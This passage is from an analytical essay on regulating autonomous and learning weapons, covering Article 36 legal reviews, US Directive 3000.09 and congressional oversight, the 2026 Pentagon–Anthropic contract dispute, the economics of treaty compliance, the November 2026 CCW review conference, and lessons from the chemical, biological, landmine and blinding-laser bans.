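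Researchers can name only a handful of states that carry out such reviews. That is too few to have created a rule of customary law, which would also bind states outside the protocol. Article 36 prescribes no procedure, and a state need not disclose its conclusion. No international body checks whether a review took place or whether its conclusion was correct.

Some governments voluntarily share information about how they review weapons. Britain has convened a forum on the subject, Australia and Israel have described their procedures to the expert group in Geneva, and Argentina has suggested that this kind of sharing could lead to a standard method. Sharing information helps a government that wants to review its weapons properly, but it would not expose one that approves every weapon.

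### Foreseeing what a weapon will learn

Lawyers who review a new bullet ask whether it causes needless suffering and whether soldiers can aim it at a military target. The soldier chooses the target, but an autonomous weapon takes over part of that choice, so its reviewers also have to judge how reliably it can tell a tank from a bus. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia expected attackers to have a "reasonable belief" that their target was military, and at least two states ask their forces for "reasonable certainty". Nobody has settled how to translate either standard into an acceptable error rate for a model, or whether a machine should have to do better than a trained soldier.

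If a weapon's model is frozen, reviewers can at least test the version that will be used in war. If the weapon learns in the field, they have to approve behaviour that does not exist yet. They would need to foresee every event that might cause the weapon to learn, work out how its algorithm would respond, and be satisfied that the resulting behaviour would be lawful in each case.

Legal reviewers could not test every sequence of events that a learning weapon might meet. Suppose a weapon can meet 30 kinds of event and learns something from each. The order matters, because what it learns from one event affects how it responds to the next. There are then 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, possible sequences of ten events. A simulator running a million sequences per second would need nearly 19 years to test them all, and real battles are longer and more varied.

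The reviewers could instead examine the learning algorithm and show that it cannot learn to do anything illegal. This is realistic if engineers have tightly constrained the learning. For example, if a gun can adjust only how far ahead of a vehicle it aims, and by no more than a few metres, reviewers can describe every way its behaviour might change. A recognition model is much harder to constrain in this way.

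### Reviewing again after deployment

Many lawyers therefore want to keep reviewing such a weapon for as long as it is in service. Tobias Vestner and Altea Rossi described one way to do this in 2021. The state would certify the weapon for a limited set of situations and admit that the certificate was incomplete. The developers would then monitor the weapon in use and report to regulators, who could reevaluate it and order corrections.

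In one respect, Article 36 is well suited to weapons that change. States that conduct reviews generally count a weapon as new if someone has modified it in a legally significant way, and the ICRC agrees. The same should apply if the weapon modified itself.

The timing is more of a problem, because the duty is preventive. If a drone learns on Monday to attack a certain kind of lorry, destroys three on Tuesday and lawyers review it on Friday, the state has already used a weapon that nobody had reviewed. Repeated reviews therefore satisfy Article 36 only if the reviewers approve both what the weapon does now and whatever it might reasonably learn to do before the next review. They must also be sufficiently certain that it won't learn anything else in the meantime.

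This means that the review schedule depends on how fast the weapon can learn. Take the earlier example of a gun that holds its fire when it expects to miss, and whose range therefore grows with practice. At the time of the review it engages vehicles up to 1,000 metres away, and there is a village at 1,500 metres. Suppose its software prevents the range from growing by more than 50 metres a day. Then

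$$\text{longest safe interval} = \frac{1{,}500 - 1{,}000}{50} = 10 \text{ days}$$

and the next review has to take place within ten days. Without the cap, the gun might reach the village after an hour of practice, and no practicable schedule would be lawful. So the cap protects the village, and the reviews confirm that it is working. For a recognition model, nobody knows how to write an equivalent cap, because there is no distance in metres between attacking tanks and attacking ambulances.

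A weapon that learns needs no new review if learning only makes it better at pursuing a fixed goal and does not raise the risk of an unlawful attack. For example, it might be allowed to learn better ways of hitting a vehicle, but not to attack one closer to civilians than the original review assumed. William Boothby, a British specialist in weapons law, would accept a system that learns to detect civilians more reliably but not one that learns to loosen its limits. He would rely on testing for the cases in between.

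Reviews would also be difficult in practice. Like the inspectors, the lawyers might have to examine every drone in a fleet that learns, and they would have to do it during a war, with people who understand both the law and the software. Some researchers suggest that weapons could report on their own learning and indicate when a review is due. This would reduce the work, but the lawyers would then depend on the machine they are supposed to be checking. It would be simpler to stop the drones from learning individually, collect their data and retrain a single model at the base, so that the lawyers would have one new version to approve.

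### The pace of change in the X-62A

Even software retrained only between missions can change faster than a legal office can review it. The X-62A is a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test flight software. In a DARPA programme, machine-learning software flew it in mock dogfights, including some in September 2023 against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over.

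The Air Force and DARPA announced in April 2024 that the X-62A team had changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. People made these changes on the ground, so this was not in-field learning, and the X-62A is a test aircraft, not a weapon in service. The number of lines is also a poor measure of how much the aircraft's behaviour changed. One altered line can matter more than a thousand others, and retraining a model can change millions of settings without altering any line of the program.

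Still, reviewers who took a month over each version could not keep up with such a team. They would have to approve a range of permitted behaviour in advance and use automatic tests to check that each new version stayed within it. They would then face much of the same difficulty in foreseeing what a weapon will learn.

### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rules on autonomous weapons are in the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which was issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The 2023 revision was still the latest version when the Congressional Research Service updated its summary in March 2026. The directive mainly determines who has to approve autonomous weapons and what tests the weapons have to pass. It does not prohibit them, contrary to a number of news reports.

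Before formal development begins, a weapon covered by this procedure needs approval from the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the under secretary for research and engineering. Before the armed forces field it, the first two must approve it again, along with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment. The deputy secretary can waive these approvals in case of "urgent military need". Directive 2311.01 separately requires a legal review, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) explains.

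The weapon must also pass tests against realistic opponents. It must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended, and if it cannot, it must break off or request instructions from the operator. These limits are essentially mission parameters, so American policy already requires some of what the United States was reluctant to accept in the CCW draft.

The directive requires new tests after machine learning has changed a system. Read strictly, this comes close to a ban on in-field learning, because a weapon that updated its targeting model every minute would need retesting every minute. The Pentagon could try to avoid this by testing the learning process in advance and treating later updates as part of the approved design. The waiver applies to the senior officials' approval, so even a weapon rushed to the front should, on paper, still be tested.

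The directive is an instruction from the department to its own staff. An official who ignored it might face discipline, but outsiders cannot use it to challenge a weapon in court, and the department can rewrite it.

### What Congress has added

Congress has so far relied on reporting requirements. The defence act for the 2024 fiscal year requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and explain why it was made. The 2025 act requires a yearly report, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The 2026 act also requires notification of any waiver. A committee that objects can hold hearings or cut off funds, but it may learn of a change up to a month after the department has made it.

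As of April 2026, Congress had passed no law on how the Pentagon uses AI models or how reliable they must be, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). It lists one related bill in the current Congress, S. 4113, and describes other options, including turning the directive's requirements into law and restricting money for autonomous weapons. If the requirements became law, even with the same wording, the Pentagon could no longer change them by itself.

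Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack. Commanders could waive the requirement, and it would not apply to defensive systems that must react faster. The group also wants manufacturers to show that an AI system is robust and explainable before they win a contract, and to document its training data and known failures.

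A five-second minimum would be easy to audit from time-stamped logs, but it seems too short to guarantee meaningful review. According to a Lieber Institute publication, Israeli operators in the first phase of the Gaza war spent about twenty seconds on each target suggested by the Lavender system, and often merely endorsed its recommendation. The certification requirement is more promising for weapons that learn, because it would take effect while the buyer can still refuse to pay. It would have to apply to later versions too, or a manufacturer could certify one model and deliver another six months later.

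### A parliamentary ban in Belgium

Belgium's Chamber of Representatives went further than Congress in July 2018, when it adopted a resolution against the use of killer robots by the Belgian armed forces. But the resolution is only a request to the government. Prosecutors cannot charge an officer under it, victims cannot use it to sue, and it does not appoint an auditor to examine what the army buys or how its software changes. If a minister ignored it, members of parliament could question the minister or try to bring down the government.

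Belgium has taken stronger measures against other weapons. In 1995 it became the first country to ban anti-personnel mines by statute, two years before states agreed on an international treaty. European law does not fill the gap for autonomous weapons, because the EU's AI Act excludes defence entirely, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*.

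Courts in Belgium and many other countries could still try an officer who used an autonomous weapon to commit a war crime. The prosecutor would usually have to prove that the officer meant to attack civilians or knew that the attack would hit them. If the weapon learned after launch to mistake ambulances for military lorries, the officer would have a good defence. A statute could avoid this difficulty by making it an offence to launch a weapon that can change its own targets, whatever it then does. The prosecutor would then have to prove only that the weapon could change its targets and that the officer knew it could.

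### A limit in a supplier's contract

A company that sells software to an army can also set conditions. In 2026, a dispute between the Pentagon (which now also calls itself the Department of War) and the American AI company Anthropic tested how effective such conditions are. Anthropic develops Claude, a large language model, which is a general-purpose program that works with text and can carry out tasks using other software. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024.

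Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's usage policy for the department had always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". This limit existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce it technically or see directly how the department used the model. The government version of Claude gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and they cannot be used to block requests. The company would therefore have learned of a breach only if somebody told it.

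In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that all the department's AI contracts include a similar "any lawful use" clause.

Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical to national defence, but said current models were not reliable enough to run them. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. The Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any similar model in an autonomous weapon, so the two sides were arguing about a future use. The restriction also did not cover the uses that journalists had reported.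 Americans for Responsible Innovation describes Claude as part of Maven, a Pentagon system that suggests targets in the war with Iran while people make the decisions.

The department replied that it needed the model for every lawful purpose and that no supplier could have a veto over military operations. America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* puts this argument well: a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Soldiers who rely on a program need to know that it will keep working. But the argument has less force against a restriction that was in the usage policy from the start and that the department had not treated as a security risk. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, Anthropic suggested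 in December 2025 that officials could call it in real time to request an exception. That proposal made the company's position look worse, because a commander could hardly be expected to telephone a software company during an attack.

On 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on the 27th to accept. Otherwise, he said, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Judge Lin later pointed out that the first measure treats a company as a national security threat and the second treats it as essential. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with it.

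The department then designated Anthropic under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. One issue in the case before Judge Lin was whether Claude could change after delivery. In a memo justifying the designation, Michael had written that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during a war, and that Claude could "drift" as the company introduced new data. The evidence contradicted this. Once the department has deployed a Claude model, its behaviour does not change by itself, and Anthropic cannot reach it, alter it or shut it down. To change anything, the company has to train a replacement, and the department and its cloud providers test each new model before approving it. The government eventually argued instead that Anthropic might deliberately deliver a corrupted new version.

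On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the designation before her violated the statute. She left the department free to end its contracts with the company.

The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation. In April, its judges had acknowledged that the "impetus" for the dispute was Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses, in an order that The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reprinted. But on 25 September they upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. At the hearing in May, one of the two judges in the majority had worried that the model was "still unpredictable", and the other had called it "a fundamental black box", according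 to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, had called the designation "a spectacular overreach". Campaigners cite the same unpredictability as a reason to keep such models out of weapons, but here it counted against a company that wanted to do that with its own model.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment if they refuse the Pentagon's demands, as Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects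 the full court to grant a rehearing because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

A victory for Anthropic would not bring the restriction back, because the department can buy from someone else. Hegseth told the company in February that many other vendors had never raised its concerns. According to Constantin, the Pentagon's technology chief was saying by September that 90 per cent of the classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic. Outsiders can't easily find out what the other suppliers have agreed to. The Intercept had to sue for the records used in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Writers for the Lieber Institute report that OpenAI's agreement with the department refers to existing policy on human control. The main such policy, Directive 3000.09, permits autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can change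 it as long as it tells Congress within 30 days.

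## What would make states join a ban and keep to it

The Pentagon can rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons whenever it chooses. A treaty would take that freedom away, which is the main reason to want one but also why a government might refuse to join, or might sign and then cheat.

### When cheating pays

Economists who study crime use a simple condition that also works for treaties. A state that cares only about its own advantage complies when

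$$g < p \times c$$

where *g* is what it gains by cheating, *p* is the chance that others catch it, and *c* is what it then has to pay. Suppose the gain is 10 and the cost is 20. Then *p* × 20 has to exceed 10, so the chance of detection has to be more than 50 per cent. Nobody can measure these quantities for a real army, and the units are arbitrary, but the inequality does help to show which changes would matter.

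If the penalty for being caught were 8 instead of 20, no inspection scheme would deter cheating, however good its hashes and cameras, because a state would gain more than it lost even if it were certain to be caught.

The timing of detection matters too. The inequality assumes that a cheat keeps its gain after others catch it, as it would if examiners proved the breach a year after the war. Nitze's standard calls for detection early enough to take the benefit away. The state then keeps the 10 only if nobody catches it, and on average it can expect

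$$(1-p) \times 10 - p \times 20 = 10 - 30p$$

which is negative once *p* exceeds one-third. Altmann's scheme, in which examiners request recordings months after an attack, therefore needs a higher detection rate than a scheme that works within days.

*p* also depends on three steps. Somebody has to notice the breach, other governments have to believe the evidence, and they have to be willing to act on it. If the chances of these are 80, 50 and 50 per cent, *p* is only 20 per cent, and the expected penalty for cheating falls to 4. The accusation about the Kargu-2 in Libya never got past the second step.

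The gain from cheating also depends on what an army believes about its enemy. An army that trusts its enemy to comply may gain 10 by cheating. If it thinks the enemy is already cheating, complying might lose it the war, and the gain from cheating could rise to 18. The chance of detection would then have to exceed 90 per cent to deter it. So a state that is complying has a selfish reason to let inspectors in, because its enemy could cheat on suspicion alone.

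A state's decision to join depends on how much it benefits from other states' restraint, which the inequality leaves out. Costa Rica has no army, so it gives up nothing by joining a ban and gains a little safety if its neighbours join too. Ukraine would give up weapons it may soon depend on, and would gain almost nothing unless Russia gave them up as well. I think this largely explains why so many states support a ban but so few of those supporters make the weapons.

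### Jamming, speed and the shortage of pilots

Most of the evidence about the size of the gain comes from Ukraine. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) cites a New York Times report from October that drones have made tanks, armoured personnel carriers and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. It also quotes Hegseth as saying that drones accounted for most of a year's casualties in Ukraine. Both claims are about drones in general, many of which have a pilot, and autonomy becomes valuable when something stops the pilot from operating the drone.

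Jamming is the most important of these obstacles. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it stops 60% of piloted drones but only 20% of drones that can finish an attack by themselves. To get 100 drones to their targets, an army would have to launch 250 piloted drones or 125 of the others. Any saving on that scale would matter to armies that use drones by the hundred thousand.

Much of the saving doesn't require the drone to choose its own target. A pilot can mark a vehicle before the link drops and let the software follow it, which most proposals would allow. Letting the drone search for targets by itself helps only when jamming starts before the pilot has found one. The pilot can also control the drone through an optical fibre, which jammers can't block, though the cable limits the drone's range and movement. Where these alternatives work, a state gains less by breaking a ban.

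Speed is a stronger argument for autonomy in defence than in attack. A gun crew has seconds to stop an incoming drone, whereas a pilot hunting lorries usually has time to check the target again. Altmann's exemption for automatic close-in defence would remove one of the best reasons to cheat, but an army could exploit it by calling an attack drone defensive.

The number of pilots also limits how many drones an army can fly. Pilots take time to train, and the enemy tries to kill them. An army with 1,000 pilots who each fly one drone can have at most 1,000 drones in the air. If each pilot could release 20, as one operator did with the Kargu swarm in May 2026, the limit would be 20,000. A rule requiring a person to approve every target would reduce that advantage. At 30 seconds a target, approving 20 takes ten minutes, which is acceptable for bunkers but too slow for moving vehicles.

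None of these pressures gives armies much reason to want weapons that learn in the field. A drone that explodes on its first attack gains nothing from such learning, and overnight retraining at a base updates the whole fleet by morning. In-field learning would help most if the enemy changed its camouflage or tactics within hours and the drones had no link home. But the army would have to accept the risk that its weapons would start attacking targets it never chose. States would therefore be much less tempted to break a ban on weapons that alter their own targets than a ban on autonomous targeting, though the narrower ban would also prevent much less of what is now happening over Ukraine.

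### Why the penalty is small

The evidence about the attack on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 was unusually good, but there was no treaty on autonomy to enforce. Even if there had been one, it's hard to see what more other governments would have done. Western countries had already imposed heavy sanctions on Russia for invading Ukraine, and Russia can veto any measure in the UN Security Council.

The Libyan case is also discouraging, because the UN panel did find a breach of the arms embargo there, yet five years later the Kargu's manufacturer was demonstrating a swarm of drones.

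Retaliation in kind, the oldest penalty in arms control, deters only if the state threatening it is holding back something it could otherwise use. Ukraine is already testing such weapons, so it can hardly threaten to start if Russia does. The self-policing in the December 2025 draft would not have helped much either, since a state that investigates itself can keep both *p* and *c* close to zero.

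### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW holds a review conference every five years. A majority in favour of negotiations formed during the year before the current conference. In September 2025 Brazil told the expert group, on behalf of 42 states, that the group's draft was a sufficient basis for negotiating. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the growth in the number of these states to more than 70. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted 66 CCW parties among them in August, and a few weeks later Human Rights Watch reported 70 parties and 76 states in total.

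The campaign's other counts are higher because they measure different things. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the campaign lists 130 countries in favour of some kind of binding instrument and about a dozen against, including the United States, Israel and Russia. JURIST reports that halfway through the conference the campaign recorded 98 states that supported negotiating a binding instrument or were open to it. An advocacy group has some reason to count generously, but even the lowest figure, 70 of 128 parties, is 55 per cent.

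The conference opened on Monday 16 November and immediately stalled. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over observers' rights. Deen identifies the observer as the European Union and says Russia contested its right to speak. Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that the conference never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure and met informally all week. He also said many delegations find the EU hypocritical for condemning Russia's war while saying relatively little about Gaza.

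The states pressing hardest for a binding protocol were Brazil, Mexico and Panama, together with New Zealand and three European countries, Austria, Belgium and Ireland. The main proposal was to negotiate one by 2028, and a dozen states were willing to try to do it in one year. Løvold describes how the wording changed over the last two days. By Thursday evening the important parts were in square brackets, which diplomats use for text they haven't agreed on. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol" with "instrument or instruments". On Friday afternoon a new text proposed a "framework protocol", a term few people in the room could explain.

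During the night the majority retreated from a framework protocol to an ordinary protocol, then to an instrument with a presumption that it would be a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two in the morning the text on the screen read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which no longer guaranteed a treaty. Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three both had been removed, and the parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead.

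The verb in the mandate may matter less than it seemed to at the time. In 2019 the UN General Assembly, on Russia's initiative, set up a committee "to elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later the committee produced a binding treaty. The main obstacles here are the consensus rule and the word "instrument", which could mean only a political declaration, whereas the cybercrime mandate specified a convention.

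The new mandate is a small advance on the old one. Under the old mandate, the expert group had to "consider and formulate" a set of elements "without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The group now has two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, defended the result as a significant step forward. Negotiators quoted in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) thought it was better than nothing and a sign that UN disarmament talks still work. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

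Russia's stated reason was that international humanitarian law already covers these weapons. It also cited a paper it had submitted in 2024, in which it argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against national defence interests. According to Løvold, people heard in the corridors that the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions.

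The American position would be more persuasive if the United States had been more willing to accept voluntary norms. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that the United States, China, Russia and Israel declined to sign a joint declaration at a summit in Spain on the responsible military use of AI early in 2026. A government may have good reasons for rejecting a particular text. Still, if the states with the most advanced weapons won't sign a declaration, the difficulty of enforcing a treaty is probably not what keeps them from joining one.

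The majority could have insisted on its wording and let the conference end without an agreement. Instead, states reached consensus in November. Austria had warned the expert group against accepting a poor definition for the sake of consensus, saying this could damage the discussion for decades. The United States replied that states needed both quality and consensus and could have both, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*.

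### Ways round the veto

Supporters of a treaty have been in this position before. When the previous review conference failed in December 2021, Amnesty International UK blamed opposition from Russia and the United States, and reported that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary. Austria's foreign minister and New Zealand's disarmament minister were already calling for new law. Five years later the supporters are still in the CCW. Russia and the United States may reasonably have concluded that the supporters would not carry out their threat to leave.

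The UN General Assembly is the obvious alternative, because it decides by vote and no state has a veto. It has passed a resolution on autonomous weapons every year since 2023. In late October 2026, 163 states supported the latest one, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. In 2025, the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). The full Assembly then adopted *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions.

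These votes overstate the support for a ban. In the 2025 text, the UN General Assembly asked the CCW parties to complete their draft "with a view to future negotiations", and a government can vote for that without wanting to give up any weapon. The abstentions are more revealing. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists 15 states that abstained in 2024, including China, India, Israel and Türkiye. The list also includes Ukraine, Poland, Romania and the three Baltic states, all of which are fighting Russia or worry that they may have to.

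The Assembly could go further and open treaty negotiations itself. It has adopted a blocked treaty before. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons. The treaty's supporters took the same text to the Assembly a few days later, where it passed by 154 votes to 3. China abstained in that vote and joined the treaty in 2020. The Assembly also launched the negotiations for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. 122 states voted to adopt that treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

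A group of willing states could also negotiate outside the UN. Canada arranged such talks for governments dissatisfied with the CCW's rules on mines, and they completed a ban on anti-personnel mines in 1997. Norway's "Oslo Process" did the same for cluster munitions in 2008. Rauf thinks a similar process for autonomous weapons depends on what the next two years in the CCW produce and on whether the majority is willing to act. Løvold thinks the time for one has already come. Waiting until the end of 2028 would show that the majority had tried everything, but it would also give armies two more years to build these weapons into their plans. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, but Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the expert group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said in March that this would realistically not happen.

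A treaty without Russia, the United States, China or Israel would not remove autonomous drones from the war in Ukraine. But the states that joined would stop buying such weapons, which would shrink the market, and they could forbid their companies to supply parts or software for them. If only some members of an alliance joined, the others would have to plan joint operations around those members' treaty obligations. The treaty would also define the banned weapons without Russian or American agreement, so it could be considerably stricter than anything the CCW might produce.

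A state with a dangerous neighbour worries that it would be disarming alone. Negotiators have two standard answers, and neither is very good. They can delay the treaty's entry into force until certain states have joined, but that gives each of those states a veto. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has this requirement and is still not in force. Or they can let members use the weapon against anyone who uses it first. Many states reserved that right when they joined the 1925 Geneva Protocol on gas and germ warfare, and so kept large stocks of gas for decades.

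### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most thorough inspections of any treaty banning a weapon. Its members declared more than 70,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and inspectors confirmed in 2023 that the last of it had been destroyed. Stockpiles are fairly easy to inspect because they take up space, and inspectors can watch and measure their destruction. It also helped that armies with masks and protective suits had come to expect little advantage from gas.

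Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to bomb the country. It handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. In April 2017 its air force dropped sarin on Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the UN and the treaty's inspectors held the government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate. The United States launched missile strikes on Syria in 2017, and did so again in 2018 with Britain and France. In 2021 Syria lost its vote in the treaty organisation. In terms of the inequality, the chance of being caught (*p*) was high, but the penalty (*c*) was too low to deter a government fighting for its survival.

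The Chemical Weapons Convention bans any toxic chemical intended for use as a weapon, so chlorine is legal for treating water but not for use in a bomb. A ban on autonomous weapons could similarly allow recognition software and prohibit its use for choosing targets. However, Syria used chlorine as a weapon, and inspectors could not have prevented this by removing chlorine, because every city needs it.

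### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped draft it, signed it, and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed bad meat, and many foreign experts found this plausible until President Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth in 1992. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection agreement, partly because it doubted inspections would catch a determined cheat.

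This is an uncomfortable precedent for a ban on weapons that learn, which would face similar problems. The equipment has ordinary civilian uses, a small team can do much of the work, and the forbidden part may leave no outward sign. The Soviet case also suggests that even a large programme can stay hidden. A germ programme can stay secret because nobody has to use the weapons. Autonomous drones are harder to hide because an army gets little from them unless it flies them, and then the enemy collects the wreckage.

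Most members of the convention seem to have complied, even though it has no inspectors. Disease acts slowly, depends on the weather and may infect the side that releases it, so *g* was small for most armies to begin with. The United States gave up its programme in 1969, before there was a treaty.

### Anti-personnel mines

The 1997 mine ban has no standing inspectorate either, and the United States, Russia and China never joined. Its members nevertheless destroyed more than 55 million stored mines. Pictures of maimed farmers and children had made the weapon shameful, and most armies had decided they could manage without it. For years, even governments outside the treaty followed parts of the ban. The United States, for example, hardly used anti-personnel mines after 1991.

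In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and Ukraine, which can't legally withdraw during a war, announced that it was suspending the treaty. Al-Monitor attributes the European withdrawals to threats from Russia, and Burkhalter (2026), in a newsletter for Swissinfo, counts them among several recent setbacks for humanitarian disarmament. Four of the five countries that left had also abstained in the 2024 vote on autonomous weapons. They presumably saw both landmines and autonomous weapons as a way for a small army to hold a long border.

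The withdrawals are bad news for a ban on autonomous weapons, but they are not evidence that states cheat. The five governments left openly and gave the required six months' notice, so their neighbours could respond. A treaty on autonomous weapons could require longer notice, say two years, but a country that expected an invasion might then refuse to join.

### Blinding lasers

The CCW succeeded with its 1995 protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The protocol has no inspections, yet no army has used such lasers on any scale since. States chose to hold back even though the technology existed. A Chinese company was advertising a portable model in 1995, and the United States cancelled its own programme that year.

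States gave up almost nothing by accepting the ban on blinding lasers. Few commanders needed the weapon, since a soldier within its range could usually be shot instead. The protocol also let armies keep the lasers they cared about, such as range-finders and target markers, because it covers only those "specifically designed" to blind. No large industry or body of trained troops depended on blinding lasers.

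Autonomous drones that attack vehicles are past that stage, since both sides in Ukraine already rely on some automatic guidance and are testing more. A weapon that changes its own targets during a mission is still close to the stage blinding lasers were at in 1995. Engineers could build one, but nobody is known to have fielded one, and armies can lawfully retrain weapons between missions instead. Weapons that hunt individual people are somewhere in between. Edwards reports that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to prohibit these weapons, along with systems whose effects people can't adequately understand, predict or control.

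### Whether a ban would bind only the honest

Sceptics argue that a ban would take a useful weapon away from careful armies without adding any restraint on reckless ones. This is a better argument than the usual complaint that criminals ignore laws. Humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate weapons and attacks whose effects nobody can anticipate, so reckless armies are already breaking the law, and a ban would newly forbid only attacks that are now lawful. If a machine can eventually tell a tank from a bus more reliably than a frightened young soldier can, the ban might even lead to more civilian deaths.

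A state has reason to cheat when the gain exceeds the expected loss, which is the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose two rivals would each gain 10 by cheating and lose 20 if caught. One has a free press, courts and a parliament that asks questions, so its chance of exposure is 80 per cent. Its expected loss is 16, and it complies. The other censors its newspapers and imprisons informants, which reduces the chance to 20 per cent and the expected loss to 4, so it cheats under the same treaty and with the same inspectors. Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations, whom CIGI quotes, also warns that negotiators risk becoming "increasingly disconnected from on-the-ground realities".

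The claim that existing law is sufficient seems to me the weaker half. A ban would forbid some attacks that would otherwise be lawful, but so does the ban on chemical weapons, since an army could in principle gas an isolated trench without harming civilians. States banned the whole class because they didn't trust commanders to use gas only in such cases, and because it is much easier to check whether gas was used than whether the harm was excessive. The same reasoning supports the ICRC's proposal to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, since an investigator would not have to reconstruct what the commander knew.

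The claim about honest states is harder to answer. Supporters of a ban usually reply that norms and restrictions on supply work even when detection is uncertain, and there is some evidence for this. The United States never joined the treaty on cluster munitions, but its last manufacturer of cluster bombs, Textron, stopped making them in 2016 because the political climate had made it hard to get approval for sales abroad. The stigma put pressure on Textron without any inspector catching a violation, because a company cares about customers and investors in a way that an army doesn't. In 2023, however, the norm did not stop the United States from sending cluster shells from its old stocks to Ukraine, an ally that was running out of ammunition.

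Restricting supply is harder for autonomous drones than for cluster bombs. The Nvidia minicomputers found at Zaporizhzhia are also sold for robots and cameras, and they reached Russia despite export controls. Controls can still make parts more expensive and their supply less reliable, which matters more to an army that needs 100,000 drones than to a workshop that needs ten. By Nitze's standard, the army's 100,000 drones are the ones to worry about. A ban on transfers would do more to keep finished military weapons from terrorists and militias than to stop them from building crude ones.

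A ban can also benefit the states that comply with it, though sceptics treat their compliance as a loss. Most states do not want to start a race in these weapons and mainly fear that their neighbours will. Two such neighbours gain from a treaty even if a distant third country ignores it. Ukraine and Poland, however, border a country that might ignore it, and no stigma that campaigners could plausibly create would outweigh that threat.

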